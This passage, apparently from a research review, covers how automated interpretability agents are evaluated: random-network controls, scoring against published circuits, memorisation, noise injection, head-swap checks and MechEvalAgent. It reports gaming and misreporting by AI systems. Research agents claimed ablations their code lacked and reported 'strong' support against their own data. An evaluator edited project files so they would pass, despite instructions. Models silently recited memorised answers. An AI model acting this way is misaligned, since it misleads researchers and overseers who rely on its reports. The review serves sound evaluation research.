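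Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on every version and described 100 randomly chosen features from each. For the main score, a language model reads a feature's description and some texts with certain tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. They chose this method because it takes much less compute than simulation and its results correlate with simulation scores.

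Trained and randomised networks had similar scores in many settings, and in the largest model their scores overlapped. But scores were near chance in one control, where each token got a new random list of numbers every time it appeared, so the network had no consistent way to tell one word from another.

The control suggests why random networks score so well. Even with random weights, a network receives "knife" as the same list of numbers every time and turns it into a recognisable pattern. A sparse autoencoder can find that pattern, and a language model can correctly describe the resulting feature as responding to "knife". This description predicts the activations very well, but it mostly reflects the vocabulary rather than anything the network computes. Bolukbasi and colleagues saw something similar in BERT, where annotators found patterns in the top sentences for random directions. Random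 networks can also pass the swap test if the translation is complicated enough.

Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In randomised networks, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The measure is crude, and the researchers call it preliminary, but it distinguished the two kinds of network, which the explanation scores did not.

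This concern applies to the agents above because many of SAGE's most precise descriptions are of single words or parts of words, such as "amnesty", "terrestrial" and the ending of "can't". These descriptions may well be correct, and features like them exist in trained models. But an agent could probably describe similar features in an untrained copy of the same model, which Han and colleagues did not test. Running an agent on an untrained copy would take no more computation than running it on the original, and would show how much of its score depends on training.

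Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models and used a single model to write and judge the explanations. They do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained networks. In the smaller Pythia models, the randomised copies scored noticeably lower, which agrees with earlier work on single-layer transformers. An earlier study of chess also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because a word is often both rare and meaningful, so a feature for a single word looks like a concept. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, does not correspond to any single symbol in the input.

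## Comparing agents with published human analyses

A published human analysis is the closest thing to an answer key for a circuit that nobody planted. Haklay and colleagues scored their agent against six such analyses, then investigated how informative the scores were.

### Six circuits and two ways of explaining them

| Task | Model | Example | Components in the answer key | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
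| Names | GPT-2 small | the Mary-and-John sentence | 18 | 6 |
| Names | Pythia-160M | the same | 14 | 7 |
| Later year | GPT-2 small | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 12 | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | "Chief Executive Officer", then "CE" | 8 | 3 |
| Coloured objects | a larger GPT-2 | the colour of one object from a list | 27 | 3 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | which object is in Box F | 61 | 4 |

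The key for the first task covers 18 of the circuit's 26 heads because it omits the eight backup heads.

The agent examines one component at a time with four tools. They list the tokens in a text with their positions, show which tokens a head attends to, apply the logit lens to a component's output, and run activation patching. The agent's instructions require some patching. After it has described every component, a second step groups them by function.

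For comparison, Haklay and colleagues gave the same language model, Claude Opus 4.1, a fixed set of experimental results and had it write its descriptions in a single pass. GPT-5 was the judge. The three measures of accuracy included how often a component's description matched its published role and how well the groups matched the published ones. Overall, the agent was no more accurate than the single pass.

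A published run on head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers, suggests a reason. The agent started with attention and logit lens results that already showed most of the answer. In the first three sentences, the head gave between 0.81 and 0.87 of its attention to the recipient's name, and its output usually predicted that name with a probability above 0.9. A model given those numbers hardly needs more experiments to write "copies the recipient's name". The same happened with FIND's concept functions, where two related words were enough for GPT-4 and running experiments added nothing.

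### Published answers that are doubtful

Some of the answer keys do not fit the networks well. For example, the "previous-token" label for a head in GPT-2 small matched the head's behavior on only 42% of the texts that Haklay and colleagues checked. An agent that reported this accurately would disagree with the key.

The published analysis of the entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem. It labels 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the box that the question asks about and copy its name. Haklay and colleagues noticed that their systems disagreed with the experts about some of these heads, so they tested all 40 on 500 examples. Of these heads, 28 attended most to the correct object in fewer than half of the examples. The output of head 5 in layer 24 most strongly predicted a wrong object from the text 66% of the time.

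The label "fetches the value" may still be right about the heads as a group. The example text lists seven objects, so a head that attends to the right one 30% of the time does better than chance, and 40 such heads could together produce a reliable answer. Replacing a head's value with one from another text raised the probability of the right object in at most 18% of examples, so few of the heads clearly made the right answer less likely. But an agent has to describe each head separately, and "usually attends elsewhere" describes many of them more accurately than "fetches the value".

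The same key lists one head in three groups and another in two. The agent has to sort components into groups by function, and it is unclear how it should earn full marks for a head with three functions. The published grouping is one reasonable way to divide the components, and a trained component may have no single correct description.

### Scores that ignore the method

The agent's score could not reflect a good deal of its work on head 9. The agent proposed five explanations, including that the head attends to names early in the sentence. Then it changed the verbs to "talked to" and "looked at", reversed the order of the names and added a third person. In other sentences it replaced the people with companies and celestial bodies. It concluded that the head works only for human names. The published description does not mention that restriction, so comparing the two cannot show whether the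 agent made a discovery or a mistake.

The run also contains an apparent error. In its final report, the agent concludes that the head encodes structural information and not the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer specific names. But it also reports that the head's output predicts one particular name with a probability near 1. A researcher reading the report would want to know why the two experiments disagree, but a judge who only compares the description with "name mover" has no reason to look into the disagreement.

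In a study by Khan and colleagues, human raters scored from 0 to 2 how well each agent's hypothesis followed from its own observations of 17 planted components. The three strongest language models averaged 1.94. The models did worse on whether their proposed experiments would test the hypothesis. In one case, an agent saw that a layer responded with stable strength throughout a text and that a few neurons dominated the response. It guessed that the layer detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens. Its experiments replaced the layer's output on spam words and disabled one neuron, but neither experiment tests whether the layer combines information. Khan and colleagues argue that even a correct description should not count as a mechanistic explanation until a causal experiment supports it.

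Grading the process this way requires people to read the plans. It also requires a rule for cases where the process and the outcome get different grades, because a language model can give the published answer without doing the analysis.

### Reciting the answer

Without running any experiments, Claude named all 16 heads in five of the key's six groups for the Mary-and-John circuit, by layer and number. Its only errors in those five groups were two extra heads in one of them. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled part of the circuit, but it got several heads wrong and misattributed the study to Anthropic.

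The agent's ordinary runs would not have revealed that Claude, the language model behind both systems, already knew the published account. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, although the single-pass system described head 9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly despite this knowledge, so an imperfect score is no evidence that an agent worked the answer out for itself.

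Claude did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit in any of several attempts, and said so. It then guessed that such a circuit would need early heads to connect each object with its box, middle heads to store the connection, and late heads to find the right box and copy its object. This broadly matches the published account, in which some heads read the structure of the text, others detect and pass on the position of the right box, and the value fetchers copy the object. Most mechanisms for the task would need steps of this kind, so Claude could make the guess without remembering the paper or running an experiment. Such a guess will get more credit when the published descriptions are more general.

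### Mixing shuffled results into the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using its evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. For each experiment on the Mary-and-John task, they shuffled the numbers in the real result and gave the system a blend of the two:

$$\text{result shown} = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{real result} + \alpha\cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

The noise level $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (intact evidence) to 1 (pure noise). The experiment tested the agent and the single pass at seven levels (0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1), with three repetitions each. Accuracy hardly changed up to 0.7 and fell substantially at higher levels.

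Evidence with 70% noise does so little harm that the result may seem suspicious. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90. Shuffling moves the 0.90 to an arbitrary word.

| $\alpha$ | Probability shown for "Mary" | Probability shown for an arbitrary word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | near 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 1 | near 0 | 0.90 |

At 0.7, the arbitrary word looks more than twice as likely as "Mary". But the system sees several sentences, each with the recipient's name standing out beside some unrelated word, and the recipient is the only thing they have in common. A careful reader could work out the head's function from that without having read any paper. Haklay and colleagues give two possible explanations for the stable scores, this kind of inference and memory.

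The fall above 0.7 rules out the simplest kind of recitation, in which the agent ignores its experiments and repeats the published role. Such an agent would have scored the same at every level, because even with pure noise its instructions still contained the example sentences and the head's layer and number, which were enough to recite that role.

The test does not rule out that Claude uses memory to choose between explanations that roughly fit the evidence, and abandons the memory when the evidence contradicts it. Such an agent would produce the same curve, and its score with intact evidence would still overstate how well it would do on a circuit that nobody has described. The arithmetic above also doesn't explain why the fall begins at 0.7, because "Mary" is still visible at 0.8 and 0.9. Perhaps the system relies increasingly on the largest number it sees.

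Two controls would help to separate memory from inference. The first repeats the test on a circuit that Claude cannot have read about. If accuracy there were just as stable up to 0.7, memory would not be needed to explain the result. The second renumbers the heads within each layer. Heads in the same layer add their outputs independently, so this does not change the model's behaviour, but "layer 9, head 9" would no longer refer to a name mover. Renumbering would catch only recall by number, and Claude might still recognise the sentences.

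Khan and colleagues designed their tests to keep agents from reciting published analyses. They excluded the two planted versions of the Mary-and-John circuit, and for their test on Llama-3-8B they chose an addition circuit that other researchers had described only after the training cutoffs of the language models they used. Recitation is therefore unlikely, but other difficulties remain. The reference roles for the ten components came from Khan and colleagues' own experiments, so the answer key is again a human analysis, and one member of the team had helped to discover the circuit. An agent can also guess some of the roles, since any circuit that adds three numbers has to bring them together. The test will also soon be outdated, because the next generation of language models will probably have been trained on the paper.

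### Swapping heads to check a grouping

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct grouping. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. So if an agent has grouped heads correctly, swaps within a group should change the predictions less than swaps between groups.

They exchange the weights that control where a head attends (KQ) separately from those that control what it writes (OV). After each exchange, they compare the model's probabilities for the next token, $P$, with the probabilities after the exchange, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measures how far each distribution lies from their average $M$:

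$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

KL is the standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, measured on 40 examples of the task, is

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\right)$$

For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

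$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.67. A head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The average over all heads measures how tight the grouping is.

The table gives this average for random groups of the same sizes as the systems' groups, for the published groups, and for the groups found by the agent and the single pass, averaged over runs. The last column gives Kendall's rank correlation between a grouping's tightness and its agreement with the published groups.

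| Task | Random | Published | Agent | Single pass | Correlation with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | -0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | -0.08 | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | -0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | -0.18 | 0.16 | -0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | -0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | -0.24 | 0.17 | -0.13 | -0.09 | 0.38 |

The later-year task is missing, probably because the published analysis puts all its heads in one group and leaves no second group to compare them with.

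Random groups always did worst and the published groups usually did best, as they should on a useful measure. The two automatic systems did far better than random but scored close to zero, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between runs. By this measure too, the agent's experiments improved its score very little over the single pass.

The five correlations vary widely. On the GPT-2 names task, a correlation of 0.74 means that the tighter of two groupings agreed better with the experts about 87% of the time, ignoring ties. On the same task in Pythia, the figure is about 52%, hardly better than chance. The other three lie between. A low correlation could mean that the measure is poor or that the published groups are, and the table doesn't show which. The published groups for coloured objects scored only 0.02, barely tighter than the agent's.

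One use Haklay and colleagues suggest for tightness is choosing among several runs of the same agent. On acronyms, the best runs of both systems scored 0.30, well above the published 0.16. But that circuit has only eight heads, so a lucky grouping can score highly.

The check has several weaknesses, some of which follow from the way it works:

- It grades groups and ignores what the agent wrote about them. An agent could sort the heads perfectly and describe every group wrongly. An ordinary clustering program, given the table of distances, could produce tight groups without any idea of what a head does.
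- Two heads that do different jobs but have little influence on the answer will look alike, because exchanging them changes almost nothing. In GPT-2 small, many heads in the published circuit have very small effects when tested singly.
- Heads in different layers receive different inputs. A head moved from layer 5 to layer 9 may fail because it now reads a list of numbers it was not trained on, even if the two heads do the same job.
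- All 40 examples come from one task. Two heads that behave alike on sentences about gifts may differ on everything else.

The check doesn't detect memorisation either. An agent that recited the published groups for GPT-2 small would score 0.21, higher than the tested agent's average of 0.03. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and acknowledge that it doesn't address some of the pitfalls.

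Tightness could be informative on planted circuits, where the true groups are known, because researchers could check whether it tracks correctness before relying on it elsewhere. The circuits that Khan and colleagues use are too small for this.

### Rerunning the agent's experiments

A different response to the problem is to check the research itself. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, present MechEvalAgent, a system built on Claude Code that examines a finished interpretability project with its plan, code, data and report. It answers yes-or-no questions about three things:

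- **Coherence.** Do the code, results and conclusions match each other and the original plan?
- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run, and does a fresh session get the same results within 5%? The session that repeats the work sees the plan and the code but not the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent then compares the two sets of results.
- **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold for at least one example in a new model and in new data, and does any new method work on a similar task?

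They tested it on 30 projects. In ten, a research agent tried to replicate a published finding, and three of these findings are among the circuits that Haklay and colleagues used. In another ten, the agent investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. Human researchers did the remaining ten. One of three human experts, all team members, also checked each project using the same questions.

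The system found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts found, and 51 that they had missed. Several would be invisible to anyone who graded the final explanation:

- In the replication of the Mary-and-John circuit, the research agent reported that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Its own test of the circuit had given -4.2% of the full model's performance.
- In the acronym replication, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit and the model. The rerun got 0.72, because the original code had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.
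- In a project on unanswerable questions, removing the circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit matters.

In the first case, Bai and colleagues suggest that the research agent may have remembered the published conclusion and written it down despite its own data. An outcome-based judge would probably have marked that conclusion correct.

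*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an earlier account of the project, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when the code contained none. In a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) describes a "validation" step that ran no experiment on the model and only checked whether a component was on the agent's starting list.

Access to the code and the ability to run it made a large difference. The full system agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time. Two reduced versions, one that read only the report and one that could read the code but not run it, averaged about 45%, and they gave projects failing grades far too often. However, the full system passed about 77% of the items. If the experts passed a similar share, two graders who passed items at random at that rate would agree about 64% of the time, so 64% is the baseline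 for judging the 80%.

The 51 extra failures also need cautious interpretation. The system examined each project three times and failed an item if any run failed it. If a single run wrongly failed a sound item 10% of the time, at least one of three independent runs would do so 27% of the time. Counting only failures that appeared in at least two runs raised agreement with the experts to 89.4%. Some of the extra failures came from differences in definition. For example, the system marked repeated blocks of code as redundant, and the experts mostly did not. The experts rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they rated only one of the three runs, and only one expert saw each project.

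### What a passing project still leaves open

Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing these checks does not guarantee good research. A project can be coherent and reproducible and still give a wrong explanation. If an agent described the blade neuron as responding to "sharp things", tested it only on knives and razors, and reported the results honestly, another session would reproduce them. The description would also hold for new examples unless they included something sharp without a blade, such as a needle.

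The generalisability checks are the most likely to let such an error through, because the system may try up to three alternatives and needs only one to succeed. A false finding with a 30% chance of fitting any one alternative by luck would fit at least one of three about 66% of the time. In some cases the system only checked that early layers played a broadly similar role in another model, which the experts did not consider sufficient. All the failures on these items came from human-written projects, which often had code tailored to one kind of network. Bai, Holtzman and Tan had already found that the part of their system that designs new test questions often misses the point.

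Most of the 20 failures that only the experts found took judgement about interpretation and scope to spot. In a project on multilingual instructions, for instance, an expert noticed that the report presented a figure of +0.13 for one neuron as an average over all tasks, when it came from a single translation task.

The evaluator is also biased towards passing projects. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files so that it could pass them, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly ended the editing, but the evaluator still leaned towards a pass when a question was ambiguous. Like the agents it checks, it could also rely on memory of a published result. It looks for outside references and remembered facts in the repeated work, but Claude usually gave no sign that it recognised the Mary-and-John circuit, so a session could "reproduce" the published result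 from memory without leaving anything for the check to find.

Tan concludes that nobody yet knows how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. Researchers could insert known errors into sound projects and count how many it catches. But they would need to show that the inserted errors resemble the ones research agents make on their own, which is the same problem that planted neurons and circuits present.
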